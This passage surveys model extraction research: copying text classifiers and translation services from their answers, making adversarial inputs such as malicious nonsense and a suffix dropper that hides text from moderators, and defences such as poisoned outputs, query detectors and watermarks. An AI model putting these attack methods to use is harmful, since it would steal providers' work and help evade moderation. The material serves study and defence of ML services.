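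The target's pretrained model affected the success of adversarial examples far more than it affected the copies' accuracy. He and colleagues used BERT-base to copy six AG News classifiers, built on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. All six copies were between 89.3% and 90.5% accurate, but their adversarial examples fooled a BERT-base target 47.5% of the time and a RoBERTa-large target only 27.7%. Knowing what the target was built on is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to fool it than to one who only wants free predictions.

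### A copy that works in other languages

A copy can handle languages that the target cannot, because the copy's language ability comes from its own pretraining. *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on MNLI. The target was an English RoBERTa-large model with 90.6% accuracy. The copy started from XLMR-large, a similar model pretrained on text in over 100 languages. The attacker sent the target about 392,000 pairs of random English word sequences and received only hard labels.

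The copy was 77.0% accurate on the English test set and averaged 67.4% on human translations of it into 14 other languages, ranging from 60.3% in Urdu to 71.8% in Spanish. XLMR-large trained on real English pairs with true labels scored 89.1% in English and averaged 80.3% in the other languages. Learning from nonsense lowered accuracy by about 12 points in English and 13 in the other languages, so what the copy had learned from the target carried over to other languages about as well as ordinary training does.

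Keskar and colleagues write that the copy does far better than its target in several other languages. That is very likely, since RoBERTa learned from English text, but they do not report the target's scores in those languages. In every language except Greek, the copy beat an older multilingual system trained on real data.

Further training on 5% of the real English pairs, nearly 20,000 of them, improved the copy a great deal, raising its score to 86.2% in English and an average of 76.2% in the other languages. Mixing the real pairs with the nonsense from the start worked less well. The paper does not report how well XLMR-large would have done if trained on those pairs alone, so some of the improved copy's skill may not have come from the target. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, training on a tenth of the real pairs had brought BERT-large to 81.9%.

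When Keskar and colleagues drew the random words from papers about COVID-19, the copy's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They conclude that the words have to suit the target's subject. The match need not be close, because encyclopedia text had worked for film reviews. A narrow medical vocabulary may draw out too little of the target's behavior, as retina images did when Atli and colleagues used them to copy general image classifiers.

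### Choosing a few hundred sentences

Later research on text classifiers mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with hard labels and limits of 120 to 960 queries. They found that random words did not work well and that random Wikipedia sentences could produce badly unbalanced labels. When they sent such sentences to a hate speech detector, it gave one of its two answers up to 30 times as often as the other.

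Their method chooses Wikipedia sentences that resemble the target's usual inputs:

1. Write a short description of the inputs, such as "This is a movie review."
2. Run every sentence in WikiText-103 through a public model trained on MNLI, with the sentence as the premise and the description as the hypothesis. Keep the sentences from which the description follows with a probability of at least 95%.
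3. Sort the remaining sentences into as many clusters of similar meaning as the budget allows queries.
4. Send the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster.

The table compares the copies' agreement with their targets, averaged over ten runs. The uncertainty rule, which Pal and colleagues had used, picks the sentences for which the copy's predictions are least certain.

| Task | Queries | Random sentences | Uncertainty rule | Dai and colleagues |
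|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The method helped most on hate speech, which is rare in an encyclopedia. It helped least on news, where random sampling over several rounds had already reached 81.1% with 360 queries, probably because many Wikipedia articles read like news. The clustering step also matters less as the allowed number of queries grows, since an attacker who can send every suitable sentence doesn't need to choose among them.

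Film reviews from IMDB still worked better as queries against the IMDB classifier than carefully chosen encyclopedia sentences. With 320 reviews drawn at random from the IMDB training set, the copy's agreement with the classifier reached 84.7%, compared with 79.9% for Dai and colleagues' method. Random sentences from SST2, which also come from film reviews but are much shorter, gave 76.5%.

Dai and colleagues also copied a hate speech detector they had built by prompting GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. With about 1,530 queries, a RoBERTa-large copy matched the detector's output on 85.4% of test sentences, compared with 59.8% for a copy trained on random sentences. Both figures are the best of ten runs.

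Wikipedia text remains a standard source of queries in research. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) test their detector on queries from four attacks. Two of these, by Krishna and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, draw on WikiText-103. The third wraps SQuAD questions in a prompt template, and the fourth generates medical questions and sends them to a GPT model.

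## Copying translation and other language services, 2020 to 2022

The text services that researchers copied in 2019 answered with a label or with words taken from a paragraph. Services that translate text, summarise documents or describe pictures have to write new sentences. Research on copying such services started late, according to *CATER* (2022), a paper on tracing copies of text generators. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, extended the attack to machine translation and tried it on the Google, Bing and Systran services.

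### Learning from whole sentences

A translation model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the source sentence and on what it has written so far. The copy learns to make the same choices. If the target translates sentence x as the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the copy's loss is

−Σ log C(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

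Suppose the target translates "The house is small" as "Das Haus ist klein". This one query gives the attacker four training examples, because the copy has to predict each German word from the English sentence and the German words before it. If the half-trained copy gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is about 1.53, and training lowers it by raising those probabilities.

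An attacker can learn much more from a 25-word reply than from a single class label, but less than you would expect from the word count, because many of the words are easy to guess from the others.

Most translation services return only the finished sentence, without probabilities, so an attacker gets a hard label for each word. Developers often distil their own translation models from finished translations, which gave Wallace and colleagues reason to expect that an attacker could copy a service the same way. But an attacker normally lacks the target's training sentences and has to send other text, which the target might translate badly.

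Researchers usually score machine translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Even strong systems score far below 100 because a sentence has many good translations.

### Copies with different data and a different design

Wallace and colleagues first copied German-to-English models that they had trained on transcripts of TED talks. Some copies learned from the target's translations of those same talks, and others from its translations of three times as much text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers also varied the architecture between Transformers, which relate each word to all the others in the sentence, and convolutional networks, which process short runs of neighbouring words.

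The table gives BLEU scores on TED talks and on news. In the last column, the researchers compared the copy's translations with the target's instead of with human ones.

| Model | Text sent to the target | TED talks | News | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer target | – | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer copy | TED talks | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer copy | Europarl | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
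| Convolutional copy | TED talks | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional copy | Europarl | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| Convolutional target | – | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
| Transformer copy | TED talks | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

The copy made with both the wrong text and the wrong architecture lost only 0.8 points on TED talks and 0.9 on news, but its translations matched the target's less closely than the other copies' did. For comparison, two Transformers trained on the same human translations with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. Every copy matched its target better than that, though the worst by only about a point.

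When the attacker had the source sentences the target was trained on, the copy learned faster than the target had learned from human translations. Wallace and colleagues think this is because a model's translations are simpler than a person's. The copy learned more slowly from Europarl sentences, but came close to the target given enough of them. The researchers used only well-written text as queries, so they didn't test whether random words, which had worked on some BERT-based services, would work on a translator.

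### Google, Bing and Systran

The researchers then copied the live services for two language pairs. English to German is a high-resource pair, meaning there is plenty of translated text to train on. For this pair, they sent the services the English half of WMT14, a public collection of about 4.5 million translated sentences. Nepali to English is a low-resource pair, with little translated text. For this pair, they sent about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They copied only Google's service for Nepali, because the others either did not offer the language or translated it poorly.

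| Languages and test | Google | Its copy | Bing | Its copy | Systran | Its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| English to German, TED talks | 32.0 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Nepali to English | 22.1 | 22.0 | – | – | – | – |

Wallace and colleagues report that every copy came within 0.6 BLEU of its target on news and on Nepali. The gap grew to as much as 0.9 BLEU on TED talks, which were unlike most of the sentences the attacker had sent to the target.

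The copies also reproduced individual quirks of their targets. One test sentence described the photon as an extraordinarily banal boson. Systran and its copy both translated "boson" as "Sohn", the German word for son, and misspelled "photon" the same way. Google, Bing and their copies all wrote "Boson".

The Nepali result is the best evidence that the queries were worth sending. The copy scored about seven BLEU points higher than the best system researchers had built from public data, which scored 15.1. For English to German, the attacker could have trained on the human translations in WMT14 instead. Wallace and colleagues trained such a model for a later test but do not give its BLEU score, so it is unclear how much the services' answers helped for this pair.

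The 4.5 million English sentences contain about 641 million characters. At official prices, translating them would have cost $12,803 with Google and $6,000 with Bing. The researchers also estimated the cost of having a program use a service's free web page. At five seconds per sentence, this would take 6,207 hours of computer time, which cost about $10 on the cheapest rented machines. One machine would need more than eight months, so the attacker would rent many at once. Neither estimate includes the cost of training the copy, and the cheaper one holds only if the service does not limit how much each visitor can translate.

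A company planning to sell translations would normally spend far more than $12,803 on a competing system. Wallace and colleagues write that companies have already been caught copying models, but their example is a disputed accusation. In 2011, Google accused Microsoft of using Google's search results to improve Bing, which Microsoft denied.

### Errors that transferred to the live services

Mistranslations can do serious harm. Wallace and colleagues mention a man who was arrested after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". They used the copies to search for inputs that cause such errors, because they could calculate the copies' gradients.

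Because the model represents each token by a list of numbers, the attacker can use the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. Let L be a loss that falls as the copy gets closer to making the desired error. Replacing a token with numbers e by one with numbers e′ changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∇L

For example, suppose the gradient is (−2, 1) and the current token is at (0.2, 0.5). Switching to a token at (0.6, 0.4) should change the loss by −0.9, while switching to one at (0.1, 0.9) should change it by +0.6, so the first is better. These estimates are approximate because replacing a word is a large change, and the gradient is less reliable for large changes. The researchers therefore took the 50 most promising tokens at each position, ran the copy on each, kept the best swap and repeated the process.

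They looked for four kinds of error in English-to-German translation:

- A targeted flip changes one chosen word of the translation. When they changed 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help, Google wrote 22°C, a pleasant temperature.
- Malicious nonsense is garbled text that the service translates as something offensive or threatening. Google translated a string ending in "tobobombier the Laaand" as a threat to bomb the country.
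- A universal trigger is a phrase that ruins the translation of almost any sentence it follows.
- A suffix dropper is a phrase that makes the service leave out both the phrase and whatever comes after it.

The researchers used 200 news sentences for the first two tests. In the flip test, they tried to turn a word in the translation into its opposite.

| Attack | Measure | Google | Bing | Systran |
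|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted flip | Of those, also worked on the service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Of those, also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The flips worked on the live service for 10% to 19% of all the sentences tried, far below the rates for digits and traffic signs. But an attacker who needs only one embarrassing translation can try many sentences on the copy for free. Producing a flip meant replacing 10% to 13% of the tokens, which may change what a sentence means. The researchers stopped the attack from inserting the opposite word itself, but some flips could still have been fair translations of the altered sentence.

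The universal attacks worked more reliably, though the researchers tested each on only one service. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of an English sentence made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its original translation, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. On Bing, the suffix dropper removed the text after it in 76 of 100 tests. Someone could use this to hide a message from a moderator who reads only the translation.

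To check whether the queries helped, Wallace and colleagues ran their attack on a Transformer trained on WMT14's human translations instead of Google's output. Adversarial inputs made with this model fooled Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made with the Google copy. Even without copying, then, related models share some weaknesses, as earlier tests on handwritten digits had found. In the simulated study, 38% of the malicious nonsense transferred from a copy to its target, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data.

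The researchers reported the errors to the three companies and sent them a defence that alters translations to mislead a copy's training. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, later listed the attack. An attacker can also find such errors without building a copy. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes a gradient-free search that uses only a service's answers. The search found nonsense inputs in Russian and English that Google, DeepL and Yandex translated wrongly or offensively.

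### Copies that beat the services they learned from

Earlier copies had sometimes scored slightly higher than their targets. In *Student Surpasses Teacher* (2022, first posted in 2021), Xu, He and colleagues looked for conditions under which this would happen regularly. Their attacker is a company with plenty of unlabelled text from its own field, such as financial news or legal documents. It sends this text to one or more general services and trains a copy on the answers.

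They tested two tasks, judging whether a text is favourable and translating German into English. The table gives accuracy for the first two rows and BLEU for the others. The second service was IBM's for sentiment and Bing's for translation.

| Text | Queries | Google | Its copy | Second service | Its copy | Copy of both | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 9,613 | 84.62% | 88.26% | 87.26% | 89.17% | 89.75% | $5 |
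| Financial texts | 1,968 | 68.35% | 83.85% | 58.73% | 85.01% | 89.82% | Free |
| Law | 2 million | 30.43 | 31.99 | 34.22 | 35.45 | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | 579,000 | 14.31 | 14.63 | 13.24 | 13.71 | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copy of a single service beat that service on the attacker's kind of text. The gains were largest, at 15.5 and 26.3 points, on financial texts, where the services were weakest. In translation, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 BLEU. Learning from both services usually helped further, except in law, where Google's translations were much worse than Bing's and adding them lowered the score.

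Xu and colleagues estimated that human translators would charge $1.6 million to translate the two million legal sentences, over 150 times the cost of querying both services. Labelling all 1,968 financial texts by hand would have cost only $98.40, so the saving there was trivial.

### Why a copy can do better than its teacher

Training tends to average out mistakes that follow no pattern. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 sentences about rising profits to a sentiment service, which labels 700 favourable and 300 unfavourable for no consistent reason. Because the copy can't tell the two groups apart, it gets the lowest loss by giving each sentence a 0.7 probability of being favourable. It therefore labels all 1,000 correctly as favourable, including the 300 the service got wrong.

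Xu and colleagues produced this effect on purpose in one experiment. When they added random noise to the probabilities from their own sentiment model, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.92% to 78.06%. A copy trained on the noisy answers was still 87.98% accurate, compared with 90.44% for one trained on clean answers.

Confidence values help because a wrong answer given with low confidence influences the copy less than a right answer given with high confidence. This may explain how the copy of IBM's service reached 85% accuracy on financial texts when the service itself was right only 59% of the time. But they are not essential. When trained on class labels alone, a copy of the clean model still scored 88.58% on film reviews, slightly above its target.

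Using two services can also cancel errors if the services make different ones. The attacker adds each sentence to the training set twice, once with each service's answer. With cross-entropy, this has the same effect as training on the average of the two answers. If one service gives "favourable" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, the copy is pulled towards 0.65, so it tends to give the more confident service's answer. Xu and colleagues also tried averaging the answers of Google and IBM directly and got almost the same accuracy on film reviews, 89.76% compared with 89.75% from adding each sentence twice. Translation services return no probabilities to average, so the copy learns from two translations of each sentence.

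They also split the training data for one sentiment model into four parts and trained a separate target on each. The four targets were 84.51% to 86.60% accurate on film reviews. A copy of all four reached 89.18%, higher than the 87.92% of a single target trained on all the data. On legal translation, a copy made the same way scored 22.97 BLEU, below the single target's 23.33.

A copy can also specialise. The German word "Klage" usually means a lawsuit in a legal text and a complaint elsewhere. If a general translator gets it right in most legal sentences, a copy trained only on legal sentences will tend to learn the legal meaning. But if the translator always writes "complaint", the copy will too, just as the copy of Systran repeated the mistake about the boson. Neither averaging nor specialising removes an error that the target makes consistently, unless the copy learned the correct translation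 from another service or from its own pretraining.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a theorem about models that move from one kind of text to another. It places a ceiling on the copy's error on the attacker's text:

copy's error ≤ target's error on its own kind of text + 2 × distance between the two kinds of text + disagreement between copy and target

The theorem limits how bad a copy can be but doesn't explain why one would beat its target. A copy identical to the target never disagrees with it, so the theorem sets the strictest limit for that copy, even though it can't beat the target. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that a copy can beat its target.

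### Narrow tests and automatic scores

Xu and colleagues compared each copy with a general service only on the kind of text the copy had trained on. A copy that beats Bing on German law may be worse than Bing at translating recipes or conversations. The researchers write that earlier copies had not outperformed their targets when both worked on the same kind of text. Their result therefore shows that an attacker can use general services to build a translator that beats them on one kind of text, but it gives little evidence about whether an attacker could build a better general translator. A higher score also doesn't mean that the copy has abilities its target lacks, since the copy may only use the same knowledge more consistently.

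The translation results also depend on BLEU, which counts matching words and short phrases without giving extra weight to important ones. Writing "son" for "boson" in a long sentence loses only the matches for that word and the few short phrases that contain it. A translation that turns a dangerous temperature into a mild one can still score well. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the 0.3 that separated Google from its copy on the Koran, are therefore weak evidence that a reader would prefer one translation to another. Scores from the simulated study also can't be compared directly with those from the live English-to-German services, because Wallace and colleagues ignored capitalization in the simulated study but counted it when testing the live services.

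Translation is also unusually easy to copy, since the source sentence largely determines the translation. Summarizing leaves more freedom, because two good summaries of a document may include different facts. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same copying procedure to summaries and image captions, but mainly to test whether hidden word choices would reveal a copy.

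## Defences tried against copying, 2016 to 2026

Many researchers who copied models also looked for ways to stop the copying. A service can return less information, alter its answers, look for attackers among its customers, or hide a mark in its answers that would show up in a copy. Each of these defences can make the service worse for honest customers, who use the same interface as the attacker.

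### Returning less information

Rounding the confidence values is the easiest defence to apply. In the earlier example of a logistic regression with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the attacker recovered 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498 from three answers with three decimal places. With two decimal places, the same queries give 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49. That copy would have almost the same decision boundary, and averaging over further queries would remove much of the remaining error.

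Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding a softmax model's class probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than training a copy on class labels alone.

Rounding worked better on decision trees, where the attack tells leaves apart by their confidence values, because it gives more leaves the same value. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the trees, but two trees remained as easy to copy as before until the values were rounded to two places. Regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, gained no protection because the predicted number itself identified the leaf, and rounding it would make the product worse.

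Tramèr and colleagues also suggested refusing incomplete inputs, if customers can manage without them. This would block the faster attack on BigML's trees and the method that uncovered Amazon's hidden input transformations.

A service can return only the k highest probabilities, which researchers call top-k truncation. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) reports that OpenAI's language models returned the top 2% of values at the time, and AI21's the top 0.03%. *ES Attack* (2020) tested rounding and truncation against an attack that generates its own images. The table shows the copy's accuracy.

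| Task | No defence | Rounding | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by less than a point on three tasks, while truncation lowered it by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on house numbers. On digits, the copy was more accurate with either defence than with none. This is probably variation between runs, and if so, the drop on house numbers may be too.

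The strictest form of this defence is to return only the class label, without probabilities. This reduced the accuracy of a copy of a 200-class bird classifier by 37 points, but reduced the accuracy of copies of BERT-based services by less than one point. On digits and traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues found that access to probabilities raised a copy's agreement with its target by at most three points. Probabilities helped more with making adversarial examples. With 50 photographs of each traffic sign, an attacker could make the target predict a chosen wrong class 25% of the time using labels and 35% of the time using probabilities.

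Withholding confidence scores also makes a model less useful to honest customers. If it returns only "healthy" or "diseased", for example, a hospital can't tell which predictions are uncertain and send those scans to a radiologist.

Tramèr and colleagues also considered differential privacy, a way of training a model so that its outputs reveal very little about any one training record. Differential privacy does not protect the model's parameters. A training procedure that ignored its data and set every weight to zero would be perfectly private, but an attacker could still recover the weights by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues thought that applying the same guarantee to the parameters might help, so that an attacker could not use an answer to tell two nearly identical models apart, but they left open how to do this.

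### Misleading the copy's training

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, concluded that passive defences do not stop attacks on deep networks. They proposed changing the probabilities so that training on them pushes the copy in a useless direction. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the altered answer y′ as a weighted average:

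y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · η

Here y is the target's real answer, η is a set of misleading probabilities, and α sets how much of η goes into the mixture. Training on an answer moves the copy's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. The defender looks for the η that turns this direction as far as possible from the one y would have given.

With cross-entropy loss, each training step changes the copy's raw scores in proportion to the target's probabilities minus the copy's. In the earlier example, the target gave a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for lorry, while the half-trained copy gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training on the real answer therefore raises the score for cat and lowers the other two, in proportion to (0.2, −0.1, −0.1).

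Now suppose all of η's weight is on lorry and α is 0.3. The service returns 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37, and the push becomes (−0.01, −0.16, 0.17), about 93 degrees away from the useful one. The copy's score for lorry rises and its score for cat hardly changes, but a customer who reads only the top class still sees "cat". If α rises to 0.5, the service returns 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and the customer wrongly sees "lorry".

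Orekondy and colleagues report that this defence withstood accurate attacks for tens of thousands of queries and multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85, with minimal effect on honest users. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, a factor of 85 is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong on less than 1.2% of inputs. For a copy that is wrong on 10% of inputs, the factor can't exceed ten.

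*Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on copying from hard labels, provides an outside test of Prediction Poisoning on CIFAR-10, although its purpose was to promote a new attack. It reports that the target's accuracy stayed at 91.56% under the defence's mildest setting and fell to 89.45% under a stronger one, and that the new attack got around the defence better than the others tested. An attacker who uses only labels has an advantage because a defence that keeps the right class on top leaves the label unchanged. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes this objection to an older defence that altered the probabilities but always preserved the top class.

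Adaptive Misinformation is meant to spare honest customers by giving wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike those the target was trained for. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the target's accuracy fell to 91.23%, 89.10% or 85.14%, depending on how readily the defence treated an input as unfamiliar. Honest customers lost more than six percentage points at the strictest setting. An attacker with photographs like those the target was trained for would mostly get correct answers, since the defence would seldom treat them as unfamiliar.

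*Isolation and Induction* also criticises existing defences for the computation they require, and builds its own protection into the target model's parameters instead of adding a step after each prediction.

### Translations chosen to mislead

Wallace and colleagues adapted Prediction Poisoning to translation. Their service returns a different but still acceptable translation, chosen for its effect on the copy:

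1. Translate the sentence as usual.
2. Generate 100 other translations of it.
3. Discard those that differ too much from the usual one. The researchers measured the match in BLEU and tried minimum scores of 70, 80 and 90.
4. Calculate how training on each remaining translation would move a copy's parameters. Return the one whose direction is furthest from that of the usual translation.

The service cannot see the attacker's copy, so the researchers calculated the directions on ten saved versions of their own translation model. The service returned its usual translation if no alternative was close enough to it, or if the best alternative would have changed the direction less than average.

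The usual translation of one German sentence was "other places in the country had similar rooms". The alternatives included "other sites in the country had similar rooms", which means nearly the same, and "another place in the country had similar rooms", which wrongly turns several places into one.

In one setting, the defence lowered the service's own BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The service's lead over its copy grew from 0.1 to 1.1 points, which Wallace and colleagues call a small competitive advantage. Offering a worse translator would also hold back copies, but it would lower both scores equally.

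The defence had a larger effect on how closely the copy matched the service. The BLEU score between the two systems' translations fell from 69.7 to 63.9 with a minimum score of 90, 57.8 with a minimum of 80, and 53.5 with a minimum of 70. Two models trained separately on the same human translations had scored 62.1 against each other, so with minimums of 80 and 70 the copy resembled the service less than an unrelated model might.

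The defence also made the copy less useful for finding inputs that the service would mistranslate. The share of malicious nonsense that transferred from the copy to the service fell from 38% to between 27.0% and 32.5%. Because some nonsense transfers even between models trained on separate data, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the defence prevented about 20% to 40% of the extra errors that copying made possible.

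The attacker in the test used the same architecture and source sentences as the service, which favoured the defence. The chosen translations might have a different effect on a copy with another architecture. For every query, the service must also generate 100 extra translations and compute a gradient for each, which is a lot of computation for a service that translates millions of sentences.

In 2025, researchers applied a similar idea to large language models with antidistillation sampling, which chooses each word partly by how much it would worsen a model trained on the text.

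### Looking for attackers in the traffic

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed, looks for patterns across a customer's queries. It measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that a customer's distances do not.

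Synthetic images can produce distances that don't follow this bell curve. Papernot and colleagues' method changes each of a digit image's 784 pixels by up to 0.1, so each new image lies within 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 of the one it came from. After the first hundred or so real images, every query is one of these near-copies, and the distances cluster at the low end.

Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false alarms. But those attacks came before the detector, so nobody had designed them to avoid it. *ES Attack* later ran PRADA on 300,000 of its own synthetic digit images, and PRADA flagged none. *ES Attack* attributes this to its images starting from normally distributed random numbers, and adds that PRADA responds too slowly for a commercial service.

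An attacker could also split the queries among many accounts. Each account would then have a shorter history, and the provider would have to work out which accounts belonged together before looking for a pattern.

Other detectors check each query separately, like Atli and colleagues' filter for unrelated photographs. Krishna and colleagues built a similar filter for text. They trained a classifier on the target's raw scores and the output of its last hidden layer to separate real examples from the nonsense queries they had made from Wikipedia text. The service would return a random answer to any query the filter flagged.

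The table shows how often the classifiers were right on an equal mixture of real and fake inputs. The shuffled inputs were real examples with their words in a random order.

| Task | Wikipedia queries | Random words | Shuffled real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The classifiers had seen only Wikipedia queries during training but also handled the other two kinds well. Even so, if the 0.7% error rate on MNLI applied equally to real and fake inputs, about seven of every 1,000 real queries would get a random answer. The share could be higher for customers whose texts differ from the training data, such as lawyers using a model trained on news. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend the filter only for tasks where real queries are hard to collect. They also expect that an attacker who knew about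 the filter could write nonsense that gets past it.

A second defence used a question-answering model that can mark a question as unanswerable. It marked 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries this way. On real questions that had an answer, the original model scored 82.1 F1, a copy trained on the Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, and a copy trained on the random-word queries scored 26.6. But an attacker can see which questions came back unanswered and leave most of them out of the copy's training set.

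Newer detectors have had to deal with more natural queries. Liu, Guo and Dong, for example, tested theirs partly on real questions from SQuAD.

### Planting wrong answers

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. Krishna and colleagues tested a watermarking scheme in which the service gives wrong answers to a few randomly chosen queries and records those queries and answers. Neural networks can memorise individual training examples, so a copy may repeat the wrong answers, while an independently trained model is unlikely to.

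The researchers altered 0.1% of the answers, or about 390 of 392,702 for MNLI. For SQuAD, each altered answer was a single word with little or no overlap with the real answer. The next table compares copies trained with and without these planted answers. Its last column shows how well each copy reproduced the planted answers when given the same queries.

| Task | Training answers | Passes through the data | Score on real inputs | Match with planted answers |
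|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Unaltered | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| MNLI | Watermarked | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| MNLI | Watermarked | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| SQuAD | Unaltered | 3 | 86.2 F1 | 0.2 F1 |
| SQuAD | Watermarked | 3 | 86.3 F1 | 16.9 F1 |
| SQuAD | Watermarked | 10 | 84.8 F1 | 76.3 F1 |

After three training passes, the watermark was clear on MNLI but much fainter on SQuAD. More passes made it stronger, but the attacker decides how long to train and has no reason to continue once the copy stops improving. The planted wrong answers barely affected the copy's accuracy, so they didn't discourage copying. Honest users also received these answers, which the provider knew were wrong, for one query in 1,000.

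The provider can check for the watermark only if it can query the suspected copy, so an attacker can avoid this check by keeping the copy private. Krishna and colleagues also list ways to remove or hide the mark. The attacker could train with differential privacy, which limits what the copy memorises about any one answer, or return random answers to any query that exactly matches one sent during the attack. The attacker could also copy the copy using different queries, which lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in *DeepTracer*'s two-stage attack.

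He and colleagues also object that a provider can't tell which customers are attackers, so it has to store the altered answers given to everyone. It might then have to test a suspected copy on millions of stored queries and pay for each one.

### A secret preference for certain words

For services that write text, Xuanli He and colleagues proposed a watermark that needs no record of past queries. The service secretly chooses between words with similar meanings and uses the chosen word in all its answers. A copy trained on those answers picks up the same preferences.

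1. List common adjectives and find one or more synonyms for each. "Great" might go with "outstanding".
2. Use a secret calculation, a hash function, to pick one word from each group. The choice looks random but never changes.
3. Whenever any word from a group appears in an answer, replace it with the chosen word.
4. To test a suspected copy, send it some inputs and count how often it uses the chosen words.

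He and colleagues also tried a version that chooses between American and British spellings.

The evidence comes from comparing the count with what chance would produce. If each group contains two words, an innocent model should match the secret choice about half the time. Suppose the suspected copy's answers contain ten words from the list, and nine are the chosen ones. For n words, each with a probability p of matching, the chance of k matches or more is

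P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i words out of n. With ten words there are 1,024 equally likely patterns, of which ten contain nine matches and one contains ten. The chance of at least nine matches is therefore 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. He and colleagues double this to get a p-value of about 0.02, because unusually few matches would also be surprising.

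More text makes the evidence stronger. At the same rate of matching, 18 out of 20 words give a p-value of about 0.0004. Larger groups of words also strengthen it, since a model that isn't a copy picks the matching word from a group of three only a third of the time. It would then match 18 or more words out of 20 by chance only about once in 4.4 million tests.

This calculation assumes that each word choice is independent, but writers and models tend to repeat the same choices. If the secret choice is "great", an innocent model that always uses "great" will match it every time, so 18 uses of that word are no more evidence than one. With four secret choices, each between two words, an innocent model that always uses the same word from each pair has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four. The provider should therefore count many different words and run the same test on models it knows are innocent.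 In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on unmarked text did match at about the rate expected by chance.

The table shows their results with groups of three words, using 200 test inputs per task. The quality scores are for the copies. ROUGE-L and SPICE, like BLEU, compare the output with human-written text.

| Task | Chosen words used | p-value below | Quality, unmarked answers | Quality, marked answers |
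|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 92% | 10⁻⁸ | 30.3 BLEU | 30.1 BLEU |
| News summaries | 91% | 10⁻¹² | 35.0 ROUGE-L | 34.6 ROUGE-L |
| Image captions | 100% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 19.5 SPICE | 19.3 SPICE |

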